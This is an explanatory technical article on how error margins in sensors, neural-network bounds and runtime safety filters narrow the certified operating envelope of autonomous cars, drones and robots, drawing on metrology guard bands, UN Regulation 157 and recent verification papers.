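# How Verification Error Margins Shrink the Usable Operating Envelope of AI Systems

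## What an error margin is and how it narrows permitted operation

An error margin is the distance an engineer or regulator keeps from a safety limit to allow for error in the model, measurement or check that locates the limit. AI systems need such margins because the usual ways of checking them are inexact. For example, a sensor can measure a distance wrongly, or a classifier that screens requests to a chatbot can wrongly flag a chemistry student's question as an attempt to make poison. Whoever relies on the check has to treat doubtful cases near the limit as if they were beyond it. Some of them are, but the rest are safe, and the system loses work it could have done without harm.

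Metrology, the science of measurement, has standard terms for how an error margin narrows what can be accepted. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology, separates the tolerance interval, which holds the permissible true values of a property, from the acceptance interval, which holds the readings at which an inspector passes an item. The guard band is the gap between a tolerance limit and the corresponding acceptance limit. A common rule sets it at twice the standard uncertainty of the measurement (roughly, its typical error). If errors follow a normal distribution, this keeps the chance that a passed item is outside tolerance to at most 2.3%. When the standard uncertainty is a quarter of the width of the tolerance interval, an inspector who wants 95% assurance about each item can pass only readings in about the central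 tenth of that interval.

A wider guard band rejects more bad items but also more good ones. In AI safeguards, a false positive is a safe action or harmless request that a check blocks, and a false negative is an unsafe one that it lets through (metrologists use the labels the other way round). With a given instrument, moving the limit to reduce one kind of error increases the other. A more accurate instrument can reduce both.

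### A car that must stop within what it sees

Take a self-driving car whose sensors report a clear road for d metres ahead. Braking at a steady a metres per second squared, a car at speed v stops in v²/2a metres. If the report were exact, any speed up to √(2ad) would let the car stop in time. Suppose instead that the report can be wrong by as much as e metres. The clear distance may then be as short as d − e, and the highest speed that is certain to be safe is

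v = √(2a(d − e)).

With a = 6 m/s² and d = 60 m, the limit falls as follows.

| Range error e | Speed limit | In km/h | Share of the error-free limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 26.8 m/s | 97 | 100% |
| 10 m | 24.5 m/s | 88 | 91% |
| 30 m | 19.0 m/s | 68 | 71% |

Because of the square root, the permitted speed falls slowly at first, and an error of half the range reduces it by 29%. Each further metre of error lowers the speed by a/v metres per second, so the loss per metre grows as the car slows, from 0.22 m/s in the top row to 0.32 m/s in the bottom row. At e = 60, the car is not permitted to move.

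The true safe set is the set of situations in which the car would be safe, whether or not anyone can show it. If the road really is clear for 60 m, this set contains every speed up to 26.8 m/s. The certified envelope is the part of the true safe set that a given check can show to be safe, at its stated level of assurance. With e = 10, the certified envelope ends at 24.5 m/s. Conservatism is the safe operation lost because the check could not show it to be safe. In this example, it is the speeds between 24.5 and 26.8 m/s. The operating envelope is the set of situations in which the operator permits the car to use its full ability. A cautious operator makes the operating envelope no larger than the certified envelope.

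Kushwaha and Biron (2025), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, call a system safe if it never enters an unsafe state at any later time. By this definition, a car travelling at 25 m/s with a wall 10 m ahead is already outside the true safe set, even though it hasn't hit anything yet, because it can't brake in time.

The speed lost to the margin depends on the actual sensor error, which the car cannot measure. If the sensors overstate the clear distance by the full 10 m, the road is clear for only 50 m and 24.5 m/s is the highest safe speed, so no speed is lost. If they understate it by 10 m, the road is clear for 70 m and the car could safely travel at 29.0 m/s, which is 4.5 m/s faster than the margin allows.

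### Bad roads and bad sensors

A real hazard can also lower the speed limit. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) gives friction coefficients of 0.70 to 0.80 for dry asphalt and 0.1 to 0.6 for wet or icy asphalt. At a coefficient of 0.3, a car can brake at only about 2.9 m/s², so its speed limit is 18.8 m/s even with a perfect sensor that has a 60 m range. That is almost the same limit as for the car with a 30 m range error. On the slippery road, a car doing 24 m/s would hit an obstacle 60 m away, however accurate its sensors. The car with the range error needs 48 m to stop from 24 m/s, so it would be safe unless its reading was more than 12 m too long, and more accurate sensors would let it drive at that speed.

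*VLM-CASE* (2026), a design for driving envelopes that adapt to their surroundings, accounts for road surface and visibility in separate terms of one formula. The road surface determines how hard the car can brake. Poor visibility doesn't change that limit but adds following distance, a little when the loss of view is moderate and close to the full buffer when it is severe.

Reaction time is also part of the physics, but the simple formula omits it. At 30 miles per hour on dry asphalt, a driver with a one-second reaction time needs about 26 m to stop, and the car covers more than half of that distance before the brakes act. In the example, one second of reaction time would lower the error-free limit from 26.8 to 21.5 m/s. The inputs can also contain unstated margins. If tyre grip were the only constraint, friction of 0.75 would permit braking at about 7.4 m/s², so a designer who enters 6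 m/s² for a dry road has already included a margin before accounting for sensor error.

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) applies this reasoning in law to automated lane keeping on motorway-type roads. A manufacturer may declare a top speed of 80 km/h only if the sensors detect obstacles at least 60 m ahead, and 130 km/h only if they do so at 150 m. These minimums assume a deceleration of 5 m/s². At that rate, a car travelling at 80 km/h needs 49.4 m to stop, which leaves 10.6 m of the required range to cover both reaction time and error. The definition of detection range already allows for sensor wear over the vehicle's life, and the system must lower its maximum speed when the road is slippery or the detection range shortens.

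### The general form

For the car, let the score V be the spare distance that would be left after a full stop, and call a state safe when V is above zero. The sensors give an estimate, V̂, which differs from V by at most δ. In the braking example, δ is e.

Engineers compute such scores for more complicated machines by reachability analysis, which works out from which states a system will end in failure despite the best possible control. Lin and Bansal (2022), in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, put the practical ceiling for the exact calculation at about five state variables. Beyond that, a neural network can learn the score, with some error. If the error is at most δ everywhere, only states with V̂ above δ can receive a certificate, and two lines fix what the certified envelope contains:

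- If V̂ > δ, then V ≥ V̂ − δ > 0, so every certified state is truly safe.
- If V > 2δ, then V̂ ≥ V − δ > δ, so every state that is safe by more than 2δ receives a certificate.

The certified envelope thus lies inside the true safe set and contains every state with V above 2δ. Safe states with a smaller score may or may not be included, depending on the estimate's error there. The factor of two arises because the estimate can be too low by δ, and the margin then subtracts another δ. If the road is clear for 60 m but the sensors report 50 m, the margin subtracts another 10 m and the car plans for 40 m. It then drives at 21.9 m/s, a speed from which it could stop with 20 m of clear road to spare.

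### Guarantees for every state and guarantees for most

The argument works only if δ holds at every state. Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025) proved a worst-case bound of this kind in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*. They trained a network with 16 neurons on a textbook problem, a point whose acceleration the controller sets, and then had a solver search the entire domain for states where the network exceeded its error limit. If the solver establishes that there are none, the bound is proved. Their first certified bound was 0.30. When they tried 0.27, the solver found a counterexample within 22 seconds, so they retrained the network near that point and certified 0.27 and then 0.243. They could not reach the next target with further training. The last successful proof took about an hour and a half, four times as long as the first.

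Such a bound tends to be wider than the typical error because it assumes the worst error at every moment along the system's path. The search for counterexamples can also be too strict. *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues, 2025) found that some apparent counterexamples came only from overly conservative bounds in its own method, which it tightened by splitting the region into smaller pieces. A short look-ahead has a similar effect. The method in *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function* (2024) certifies states whose true score has a lower bound above zero, but over a short horizon it misses states from which the system would reach its goal safely a little later.

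A statistical guarantee covers most states instead of all. Lin and Bansal draw 75,683 random starting states from the whole state space and simulate the controller from each one. They find the highest score the network gave to any state whose run ended in failure, discard every state with that score or a lower one, and draw again from the states that remain, until a fresh batch produces no failures. With a confidence that they set extremely close to 1, at most one in a thousand of the remaining states is unsafe. In a problem with three cars that must avoid one another, they then tested a million certified states and found five unsafe, where a worst-case proof would have allowed none. *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) obtains the same form of guarantee by conformal prediction, a method that uses past errors to set a margin covering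 a new error with a chosen probability. Higher confidence requires more data or a wider margin.

Lin and Bansal's δ also has a narrower meaning than the δ of the two-line argument. It measures how high the network scores states from which its own controller fails. If the network scores a safe state too low, that error does not affect δ, but the state can go uncertified even when it is safe by a wide margin.

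### Why many dimensions make it worse

Each of the three cars has two position coordinates and a heading, which makes nine numbers. If a margin trims 10% from the range of each of nine independent quantities, 0.9⁹, or about 39%, of the volume remains. With three quantities, 73% would remain. To keep half of the nine-dimensional volume, the margin could take no more than 7.4% of each range. The loss grows with the number of quantities because a state is excluded if it lies too near any one of its limits, and with more limits, more states lie near at least one.

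This calculation assumes a box with independent sides and counts every state equally. A machine that spends its time in the middle of the box loses little, but one whose useful work lies near the edges can lose more than the change in volume suggests. Lin and Bansal's correction instead applies one cutoff to one score. It removed 26% of the network's safe set in the three-car problem, compared with 0% and 10% in two three-dimensional single-car problems. They interpret the larger cut as a sign that the network is less accurate in higher dimensions, though three problems are too few to establish a rule. That inaccuracy would be a separate difficulty from the geometry of the box.

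One region with large errors can also set the margin for all the others. Lin and Bansal deliberately stopped training a network early, and its errors were concentrated around one heading of the car. A uniform correction then enlarged the forbidden zone at every heading, even where the network was nearly right. When they sorted the states into ten groups and corrected each group separately, the safe volume grew by 35% under the same form of guarantee. *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (2023) also notes that, under uniform correction, outlying errors can leave a very conservative safe set.

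### Smaller than what?

Whether an error margin shrinks the operating envelope depends on what it is compared with. It can only reduce the operation that a perfect check would permit. But nobody has a perfect check, and where the law bans unverified systems, even a loose certificate expands the envelope, because no operation is allowed without one. The original text of Regulation No. 157 capped automated lane keeping at 60 km/h. RDW's *ALKS*, a page from the Dutch vehicle authority, describes the capped system as primarily a traffic jam assistant. The cap was far below what the cars can physically do, but it still allowed more than a ban would have. The later version allows 130 km/h and lane changes. The same reasoning applies to the first global rules for fully autonomous driving, which a UN forum adopted in June 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026)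 reports that manufacturers must demonstrate that their systems pose no unreasonable risk. Wherever approval is a condition of driving, a company that can demonstrate this only for modest speeds still gains permission to operate at those speeds.

Another baseline is a system that already runs unchecked. Measured against it, a margin removes both safe and unsafe operation, and only the safe part is a loss. The 26% in the three-car problem is the reduction in what the network had labelled safe, which included states that led to collisions, so it does not measure conservatism. In one of the single-car problems, the network had been slightly too cautious, and the check made its safe set larger.

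Who bears the burden of proof determines which side of a limit the margin falls on. OIML gives the example of a speed trap on a road with a 100 km/h limit, where the radar has a standard uncertainty of 2%. Police who want to be 99.9% sure that a driver broke the limit can write a ticket only at a reading of 107 km/h or more, so the margin favours the driver. If drivers had to prove with the same radar, and to the same standard, that they had kept within the limit, they would need a reading of about 94 km/h or less.

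## How loose bounds on neural networks shrink certified regions in control

In the braking example, the margin came from a sensor. A car steered by a neural network needs a further margin even if its sensors are perfect, because nobody can test the network in every situation. Engineers instead calculate a certified bound, which is a proven upper or lower limit on the network's output over a whole set of situations. A certified bound is always valid, but engineers call it loose if it is far from the network's actual maximum or minimum output over that set. Loose bounds can make a controller fail certification in situations where it is safe.

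### One pass through the loop

Certifying a neural controller means repeating four steps:

1. Choose a set of starting states, such as every position within 1 m of the lane centre.
2. Bound the values that each layer of the network can take, given the bounds on the layer before it. The bounds on the last layer enclose every command the network could issue.
3. Combine the commands, the starting states and the physics into a set that contains every state the car could reach by the next time step.
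4. Compare this reachable set with the safety limit, then use it as the starting set for the next pass.

Interval arithmetic, the simplest bounding method, stores only a lowest and a highest value for each quantity. To bound a sum, it adds the lowest values together and the highest values together. This is fast, but it discards all information about which values occur together.

Suppose a car is x metres to the right of the lane centre, with x between −1 and 1, and a controller halves this offset at each step. The command is u = −x/2, so the next offset is x + u = x/2, which lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Interval arithmetic ignores the correlation between position and command. It adds the range of x to the range of u, which is −0.5 to 0.5, and gets −1.5 to 1.5, three times the true width. The car could reach 1.5 only if it were 1 m to the right and the controller steered it further right, which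 never happens.

The error compounds when each step's result becomes the next starting set. The true offset halves at every step, while the interval bound grows by 50%. If the lane allows 2 m on either side, certification fails at the second step, although the car never gets more than 1 m from the centre. After five steps, the interval bound is 243 times too wide.

*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) tested an interval-based tool on the equations of motion of a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, over ten steps from 128 random starting sets. In up to 95% of cases, the certified set grew until the numbers overflowed and its volume became infinite. Dividing each starting set into 64 parts still gave very conservative results.

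### Linear relaxation

Linear relaxation preserves part of the correlation by bounding each quantity between two linear functions of the input instead of two fixed numbers.

Many networks are built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. For inputs z between −1 and 1, the output lies between the lines z/2 and z/2 + 1/2. Suppose the lane controller is a network with two such units:

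u = −½ ReLU(x) + ½ ReLU(−x).

This equals −x/2 exactly. When the lines replace the units, the command lies within 1/4 of −x/2. The next offset therefore lies within 1/4 of x/2 and is at most 0.75 m. This bound is wider than the true range but half as wide as the interval bound.

| Steps | True largest offset | Linear relaxation | Interval arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 m | 0.75 m | 1.50 m |
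| 2 | 0.25 m | 0.56 m | 2.25 m |
| 3 | 0.13 m | 0.42 m | 3.38 m |
| 5 | 0.03 m | 0.24 m | 7.59 m |

The linear bound is still almost eight times too wide after five steps, but it shrinks, so it proves that the car returns to the centre.

Preserving correlations takes extra computation, and the amount depends on how much correlation the method preserves. Some earlier tools tracked correlations through the physics but lost them by converting the set of states to plain intervals before passing it to the network. Shen and Chou keep the linear form at both stages. On a network with random, untrained weights, they compared their tool with CROWN, a standard linear relaxation method, applied to all ten time steps at once. CROWN's sets were slightly tighter, but it took about 100 times as long.

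Even with linear bounds, the excess can become large over long periods. Shen and Chou compared the certified volume for a quadrotor under neural control with the volume that dense sampling found. The median ratio was 1.9 over the standard period and 18.6 over a period five times as long. These figures exclude the 42% of runs in which the certified set became infinite. For a learned model that predicts the quadrotor's motion one step at a time, the ratio rose only from 1.3 to 1.9. Sampling can miss extreme states, so these ratios somewhat overstate the looseness.

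The number of state variables alone does not determine how loose the bounds are. For six linked quadrotors with 72 state variables, the certified sets were on average 1.37 times as wide as the sampled ones in the position directions. For a ten-joint robot arm with only 40, the certified range of the hand's position was 1.8 times as wide as it should have been in one direction and almost twice as wide in the other.

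### Splitting a region until its bounds are tight

Bounds are usually tighter over small regions than over large ones. If an engineer splits the lane example at x = 0, neither ReLU unit bends inside either half, so linear relaxation is exact and the two halves together give the true range of −0.5 to 0.5. Interval arithmetic improves more slowly. Its bound falls from 1.5 m to 1 m with two pieces and 0.75 m with four.

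Branch-and-bound does this splitting selectively. For each piece, the software tries to prove that the piece is safe or to find a real violation. If it can do neither, it splits the piece and tries again. In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) found that the pieces had to be smallest where the tested quantities were close to zero, the pass/fail threshold. Far from zero, loose bounds were enough. Therefore, when a score falls gradually towards its limit, any finite amount of splitting leaves a strip of safe states without a certificate, although more computing time makes the strip thinner.

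The number of pieces grows quickly with the number of variables. Halving a box along every side produces 4 pieces in two dimensions and 256 in eight. Shen and Chou could run the pieces in parallel on a graphics processor. In one test, using eight pieces reduced the certified volume by 70% and increased the running time from 2.1 to 4.8 milliseconds. Splitting helped the ten-joint arm less. Dividing its starting set into 512 pieces took seven times as long and narrowed the certified range of the hand in one direction from 0.84 to 0.74, while sampling gave a range of 0.48. The small improvement is unsurprising, since 512 pieces are only enough to halve nine of the 40 variables once.

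### How one loose term cost most of a region

*Data-based Low-conservative Nonlinear Safe Control Learning* (Modares, Kiumarsi and Modares, April 2026) shows how much a single loose term can matter. The paper presents a controller for a simulated robot arm with one link and a flexible joint. The controller is a learned linear rule, not a neural network, but certifying it also requires bounds on a nonlinear function over a region. The four state variables are the angle and speed of the motor and the angle and speed of the link.

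The team fixed the shape of the region in advance, as a template with 68 flat sides. They then used each method to certify the largest possible copy of the template from the same 80 steps of recorded data. A general bound, based on the steepest slope of the nonlinear terms, certified a copy at 0.1668 of full scale. A method that used the exact values of those terms at chosen points, called nodes, certified one at 0.8914, 5.34 times as large.

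The scale multiplies the distance from the centre to every side of the template, so all four dimensions grow by a factor of 5.34 and the volume grows by 5.34⁴, or about 816. The general bound certified 0.08% of the template's volume, and the node method certified 63%. The permitted range of the motor's angle grew from about 1.6 degrees either side of centre to 8.8 degrees.

The general bound did so badly because it made the nonlinear part of the motion look 17 times as large as it was. Most of that part is a damping force that depends on the cube of the link's speed. In the certified region, this speed is at most 0.223 radians per second, so its cube is at most 0.011. The general bound put the figure at 0.190, and the reported limits of the region make it possible to work out why:

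- The bound multiplies the steepest slope of the cube by a distance. At its steepest, a cube rises three times as fast as it does on average between zero and that point, which gives a factor of 3.
- The distance is that of the whole state from rest, about 1.28, when only the link's speed of 0.223 matters. This gives a factor of about 5.7.

Nearly all of the 1.28 comes from the motor's speed, which does not affect this damping force. As in the lane example, the bound combines unrelated values.

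The nonlinear terms could be larger between the nodes than at them, so exact values at the nodes were not enough. The method therefore adds a correction that makes the function bowl-shaped. Such a function is largest at a corner of a flat-sided region, so checking the corners is sufficient. The correction is itself an error margin, and its size greatly affected the result.

| Method | Scale | Share of template volume |
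|---|---|---|
| General slope bound | 0.167 | 0.08% |
| Exact values, correction in every direction | 0.089 | 0.006% |
| Exact values, correction only where the function curves, 1 cell | 0.445 | 3.9% |
| The same with 4 cells | 0.791 | 39% |
| The same with 16 cells | 0.891 | 63% |

Exact values did worse than the general bound when the correction was crude. Confining the correction to the curved directions raised the scale to 0.445, and splitting the region into cells then doubled it. Splitting helps because the correction grows with the square of a cell's width. Modares and colleagues needed to divide only the link's angle and speed, because no other variables enter the nonlinear terms. Dividing all four variables equally finely would have taken 256 cells instead of 16. Going from 16 to 64 cells brought no further gain, which suggests that something other than the correction was by then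 limiting the scale.

Each method also produced its own controller, so the factor of 5.34 reflects the difference between two complete design procedures. Some of the gain may come from a better controller.

### Training a network to be easy to certify

Two networks can behave identically and still differ in how tightly software can bound them. The lane controller could also use a single ReLU unit:

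u = −½ ReLU(x + 1) + ½.

This network gives the same command as the earlier one for every x between −1 and 1. Because x + 1 is never negative in that range, the unit is linear throughout, and linear relaxation gives the exact answer without splitting. Certified training aims to produce such networks by including the certified bound in the training objective.

*Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) used certified training to enlarge regions of attraction. A region of attraction is a set of starting states from which the system returns to a target state, such as a drone hovering level. The proof that the system returns relies on a Lyapunov function, an energy-like score that must fall at every step. The previous leading method searched for individual states at which the score failed to fall and trained on them. This removes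 the failures that the search finds but does not tighten the bounds.

Shi and colleagues trained on boxes of states instead. For each box, they calculated an upper bound on the worst violation of the condition and adjusted the network to reduce it. They split any box that still failed and kept training. They also had to reward large regions, because training could otherwise have met the condition by shrinking the region to almost nothing.

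| System | State variables | Method | Volume of region | Training time | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | Earlier | 239 | 8.4 min | 33 s |
| Pendulum | 2 | Certified training | 505 | 1.7 min | 1.8 s |
| Quadrotor, state known | 6 | Earlier | 3.29 | 8.1 min | 1.1 h |
| Quadrotor, state known | 6 | Certified training | 54.4 | 1.5 h | 49 s |
| Quadrotor, state estimated | 8 | Earlier | 0.0000000067 | 7.5 min | 8.9 h |
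| Quadrotor, state estimated | 8 | Certified training | 0.0000011 | 2.0 h | 0.8 h |

The volumes combine different units, so they can be compared only within one system. For the quadrotor that has to estimate its own state, the region grew 164-fold, equivalent to a factor of only 1.9 in each of its eight dimensions. The new region still fills just 0.1% of the box of states under study, compared with 1% for the six-variable quadrotor and 88% for the pendulum. Some of the remaining states may be impossible for any controller to recover from, so conservatism may not account for all of the missing share. The two methods also produced different controllers, so tighter bounds may not explain the whole improvement.

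Certified training moves much of the computation from verification to training. The total time rose from 1.2 to 1.5 hours for the six-variable quadrotor but fell from 9 to 2.8 hours for the eight-variable one. Training for the eight-variable quadrotor began with 44,032 boxes and ended with 20 million, of which 94% already passed. The final verification started from these boxes and still had to examine 2.7 billion. When Shi and colleagues started it from the whole region instead, it had not finished after 12 hours.

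Training a network to be easy to bound might make it worse at its task. Shen and Chou tested for this by adding a penalty on the size of the certified reachable sets to the usual training objective. They trained models and controllers for two tasks, flying a quadrotor and pushing a T-shaped object across a table, and tested them on 1,000 random starting sets. The reachable sets became much tighter. Shen and Chou describe the loss in prediction and tracking accuracy as slight, but show it only in a plot.

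In the planning tests, all methods succeeded about equally often when disturbances were absent or small. Under large disturbances, planning that used certified models and accounted for reachable sets succeeded more often than ordinary planning with ordinary models, especially for the quadrotor. On these tasks, at least, training for tight bounds reduced performance only slightly, if at all, and sometimes improved it.

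### Verifying neural barrier functions

A control barrier function is nonnegative on safe states and is used to keep a system within them. When the function is a neural network, a verifier must prove that at every state on the boundary of the safe set, at least one permitted command keeps the function from falling below zero. Whether it falls depends on the network's slope multiplied by the system's motion, so the verifier has to bound a product of two uncertain quantities, and a loose bound on either one loosens the bound on the product.

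Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions with Smooth Nonlinear Activations*, tightened the bound on the slope by replacing a linear relaxation with the exact extremes of each tanh unit's slope. These extremes are easy to calculate over any interval because a tanh curve is steepest at zero and flattens on both sides. For one quadrotor network, the share of boundary boxes that passed rose from 37.5% to 92.8%, and the running time fell from 1,503 to 903 seconds. The network was unchanged, so the whole gain came from the tighter bound. The barrier function was still not certified, because certification requires every box to pass.

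Adding a safety margin can also abruptly erase the gain from a tighter bound. When Zhang and colleagues made the safety condition stricter by raising a parameter from 0 to 0.5, the share of boxes verified fell from 92.8% to 44.7%. That was for a network with adversarial training, which exposes it to worst-case disturbances. For a network with ordinary training, the tighter bound verified 71.2% of the boxes and the looser one 48.8%, but raising the parameter to just 0.1 reduced both figures to 13.2%. Zhang and colleagues explain that ordinary training had left many boxes passing only narrowly, so a slightly stricter condition made them fail.

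Their method can also miss a box that the boundary enters and leaves through the same side, because it looks for the boundary by checking whether the function changes sign between the box's corners.

A loose bound that is quick to calculate is often better than an exact one. Vertovec and colleagues fully verified barrier functions for six test systems by combining linear bounds with splitting. The smallest system took 1.7 seconds with this method and 635 seconds with a solver that works with the exact nonlinear conditions. The exact solver ran out of time on two harder problems, which the linear method finished in 25 and 145 seconds. The linear method needed 36 minutes and three million regions for the hardest case, a pole balanced on a moving cart.

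### Passing approximation error on as a disturbance

A neural network can also stand in for the physics, for example when the real equations are unknown or too slow to compute. Its error then has to enter the certificate somewhere. Mathiesen and colleagues treat it as a disturbance. Suppose a proof shows that the network's prediction N(x) differs from the true motion f(x) by at most ε everywhere in a region. The true motion is then

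f(x) = N(x) + d, where d is unknown but never larger than ε.

With some disturbance of at most ε, the network model can therefore reproduce anything the real system can do. A controller that keeps the model safe against all such disturbances also keeps the real system safe. Like other worst-case bounds, this one assumes the worst error at every moment. The real error is a fixed function of the state and may never behave that way, so the method again discards a correlation.

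In the lane example, suppose the car must stay within 1 m of the centre. With exact bounds, its next offset is at most 0.5 m plus the model error ε, so the certificate holds for model errors of up to 0.5 m per step. Linear relaxation raises the 0.5 m to 0.75 m, so the model error can be at most 0.25 m. Interval arithmetic leaves no room for model error. Loose bounds and model error both count against the same 1 m limit, so a tighter bound can make a less accurate model acceptable.

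Modares and colleagues measured the effect of larger disturbances on a system with three variables. With a disturbance limit of 0.005, they certified a cube extending 1.78 units on either side of the centre. Doubling the limit to 0.01 reduced this to 1.37 units, which cut the volume by more than half. At 0.03, their method could not certify any of the sizes they tried. Part of the loss occurred because the disturbance also corrupted the data they used to learn the controller.

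A low average error does not guarantee a small ε. Mathiesen and colleagues examined a network that predicts 50 steps of a system's motion. Its mean squared error on held-out data was 0.002, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.045, but they found 1,955 counterexamples in which the error exceeded 0.1. They certified an error of at most 0.1 over 97.2% of the domain, so a designer could still rely on the network there. They also note that ε can vary across the domain.

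Certifying ε can also take a lot of computation. In another test, Mathiesen and colleagues replaced a large network with one that had 98.4% fewer parameters and certified that the two never differed by more than 0.6. The proof took 89 hours and 3.5 million boxes, and they warn that the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Shen and Chou certify behaviour only with respect to their learned models, and suggest covering the remaining error with a statistical margin from conformal prediction. A robot can also estimate its model error while running, so it does not have to apply the worst-case margin everywhere.

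## How safety filters pay for model error while a robot is running

A safety filter works while the robot is running, whereas engineers finish the calculations in the previous section before the robot moves. At each step, the filter uses a model to predict the result of the action that the robot's ordinary controller proposes, and changes the action if the result would break a safety condition. Because the model is imperfect, the filter needs an error margin at every step, which reduces the robot's speed and freedom of movement.

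### The condition and its margin

Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values*, use this form of the condition:

h(predicted next state) − c ≥ (1 − γ) h(current state).

Here h is the control barrier function, which gives each state a score, and γ (above 0 and at most 1) is the share of its current score that the robot may lose in one step. With γ = 0.25, a robot with a score of 40 may drop to 30 but no lower. If the true next score is never below the prediction by more than the error margin c, the score never becomes negative and the robot stays safe. Among the actions that satisfy the condition, the filter picks the one closest to what the controller proposed.

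Suppose a robot drives straight at a wall and h is its distance from the wall in centimetres. If it advances by a, the predicted next score is h − a, and the condition becomes a ≤ γh − c. With γ = 0.25 and the wall 40 cm away, the robot can advance at most 10 cm with no margin, and at most 10 − c cm with a margin of c.

| Margin c | Largest permitted advance at 40 cm | Closest distance at which the robot may stand still |
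|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 10 cm | 0 cm |
| 1 cm | 9 cm | 4 cm |
| 5 cm | 5 cm | 20 cm |
| 10 cm | 0 cm | 40 cm |
| 12 cm | none: it must retreat by 2 cm | 48 cm |

The robot can stand still no closer to the wall than c/γ, which is 4 cm for a 1 cm margin. In the last row, it has to reverse by at least 2 cm in one step. If it can't, no action satisfies the condition, and engineers call the filter infeasible. Widening the margin for safety can therefore leave the robot without any approved action, even where standing still would have been harmless.

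The condition also assumes an exact measurement of the robot's current state. Suppose the robot's distance reading can be wrong by up to e. A designer who treats the two scores in the condition as separately uncertain needs a margin of e for the predicted score plus (1 − γ)e for the current one, or 1.75e in total. But one wrong reading shifts both scores by the same amount, so most of the error cancels, and a margin of γe, or 0.25e, is enough. For a 2 cm reading error, the first margin adds 14 cm to the closest standing distance and the second adds 2 cm. As with interval arithmetic in the lane example, most of the larger margin comes from ignoring the correlation between the errors.

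Trakas and colleagues cite adaptive filters that include bounds on this estimation error in the condition. Their own method measures model error by comparing predictions with the true state, so a robot that can only estimate its state would need an additional allowance for error in that estimate.

### Testing smaller margins on live data

The right value of c depends on the model error, which designers rarely know in advance. Trakas and colleagues start with a full margin, which must be established beforehand and known to always cover the error and always leave at least one permitted action. While the robot runs, they test smaller margins, and the filter uses the smallest one that has passed. Switching to a smaller margin cannot make the filter infeasible, because a smaller margin permits every action that a larger one permits.

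At each step, the robot compares the true score with the predicted one. An exceedance occurs when the true score falls below the predicted score by more than the candidate margin. The test uses a single number, called an e-value, to track the evidence that the chance of an exceedance is below a permitted level α. The e-value starts at 1.

In the paper's worked example, α is 0.1. The robot multiplies the e-value by 1.05 after every step without an exceedance and by 0.55 after every step with one. If the true chance of an exceedance is exactly 10%, the average multiplier is 0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1, so the e-value does not grow on average. If the chance is higher, the e-value shrinks on average. Because the e-value starts at 1 and is never negative, in both cases it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. A robot that accepts a candidate when its e-value reaches 20 therefore has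 at most a 5% chance of false certification, which means accepting a margin whose exceedance risk was at or above 10% throughout the test. The 5% limit holds even though the robot checks after every step.

A candidate needs 62 consecutive steps without an exceedance to reach the threshold of 20, since 1.05⁶¹ is 19.6 and 1.05⁶² is 20.6. One exceedance cancels the gain from about 12 clear steps. Under the same updating rule, a stricter limit of α = 0.01 reduces the multiplier for a clear step to 1.005, so the candidate needs 601 clear steps.

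The robot can test several candidate margins at once without raising the chance of false certification. Any step that supports a small margin supports a larger one at least as strongly, so all the candidates can share the same threshold.

### Time and violations in a maze

Trakas and colleagues simulated a wheeled robot crossing a 9 m by 9 m maze with walls and cones. Every 0.2 seconds, an unmodeled disturbance pushed the robot up to 1 cm in a random direction. The full margin was also 1 cm, and the seven candidate margins ranged from 30% to 90% of it. The team ran each method 200 times.

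The certified methods in the table below had to keep the exceedance risk at or below 30% at every step. A candidate passed its test at α = 25%, with a 20% chance of any false certification over the whole run. The two versions differ in how tightly they bound possible increases in risk. A violation is a step where the true score fell by more than a quarter, meaning h(next state) < 0.75 h(current state).

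| Method | Average margin, as share of full | Time to goal | Steps with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | – | 42.2 s | 55.7% |
| Filter with zero margin | 0% | 48.7 s | 24.9% |
| Certified margin, tightest risk bound | 52% | 51.3 s | 7.4% |
| Certified margin, coarsest risk bound | 97% | 54.4 s | 0.1% |
| Full margin | 100% | 54.4 s | 0.0% |

The full margin added 5.7 seconds compared with a zero margin. The best certified version recovered 3.1 of those seconds, but with a violation in about one step in fourteen. An existing method called quantile tracking, which raises the margin after an exceedance and lowers it otherwise, did almost the same, with 51.2 seconds and 8.0% violations. However, it controls only the average over time, and the exceedance risk went above 30% at some point in an estimated 65.5% of its runs, compared with none of the certified runs.

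A robot can violate the condition without colliding. If its score drops from 8 cm to 5 cm, for example, it has violated the condition but is still in the safe set. In the maze, the margin does not seem to have prevented any collisions. The average time counts a failed run as 120 seconds, and the times varied so little that every run must have reached the goal, including those with no margin or no filter. In a second test, in a corridor with cones, the robot hit something every time without a filter, but a filter with zero margin was again enough to get it through. The maze is therefore a much better test of a margin's drawbacks than of its benefits.

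The 30% limit also gives little assurance about a whole journey, because the risk can recur at every step. With these settings, the paper's bound on the chance that the robot ever leaves the safe set reaches 100% after 12 steps, or 2.4 seconds. The robot did far better than that, but the proof does not guarantee that it will.

### How fast the risk can rise

Passing a test shows only that the exceedance risk was below α at some time during the test, and the risk could have risen since. In another of the paper's examples, which uses simulated share prices, a margin for daily losses passed its test on day 725, but its risk later rose above the limit again.

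To use a certified margin, the filter needs a bound on how much the risk could have increased since the margin was tested. The risk can increase because the robot has moved, because it is taking different actions, or because the disturbance has changed. The designer has to supply a bound for each cause, and the filter adds them up. In the maze, the risk limit was 30%, so a margin tested at 25% could be used only while the total possible increase was at most 5 percentage points.

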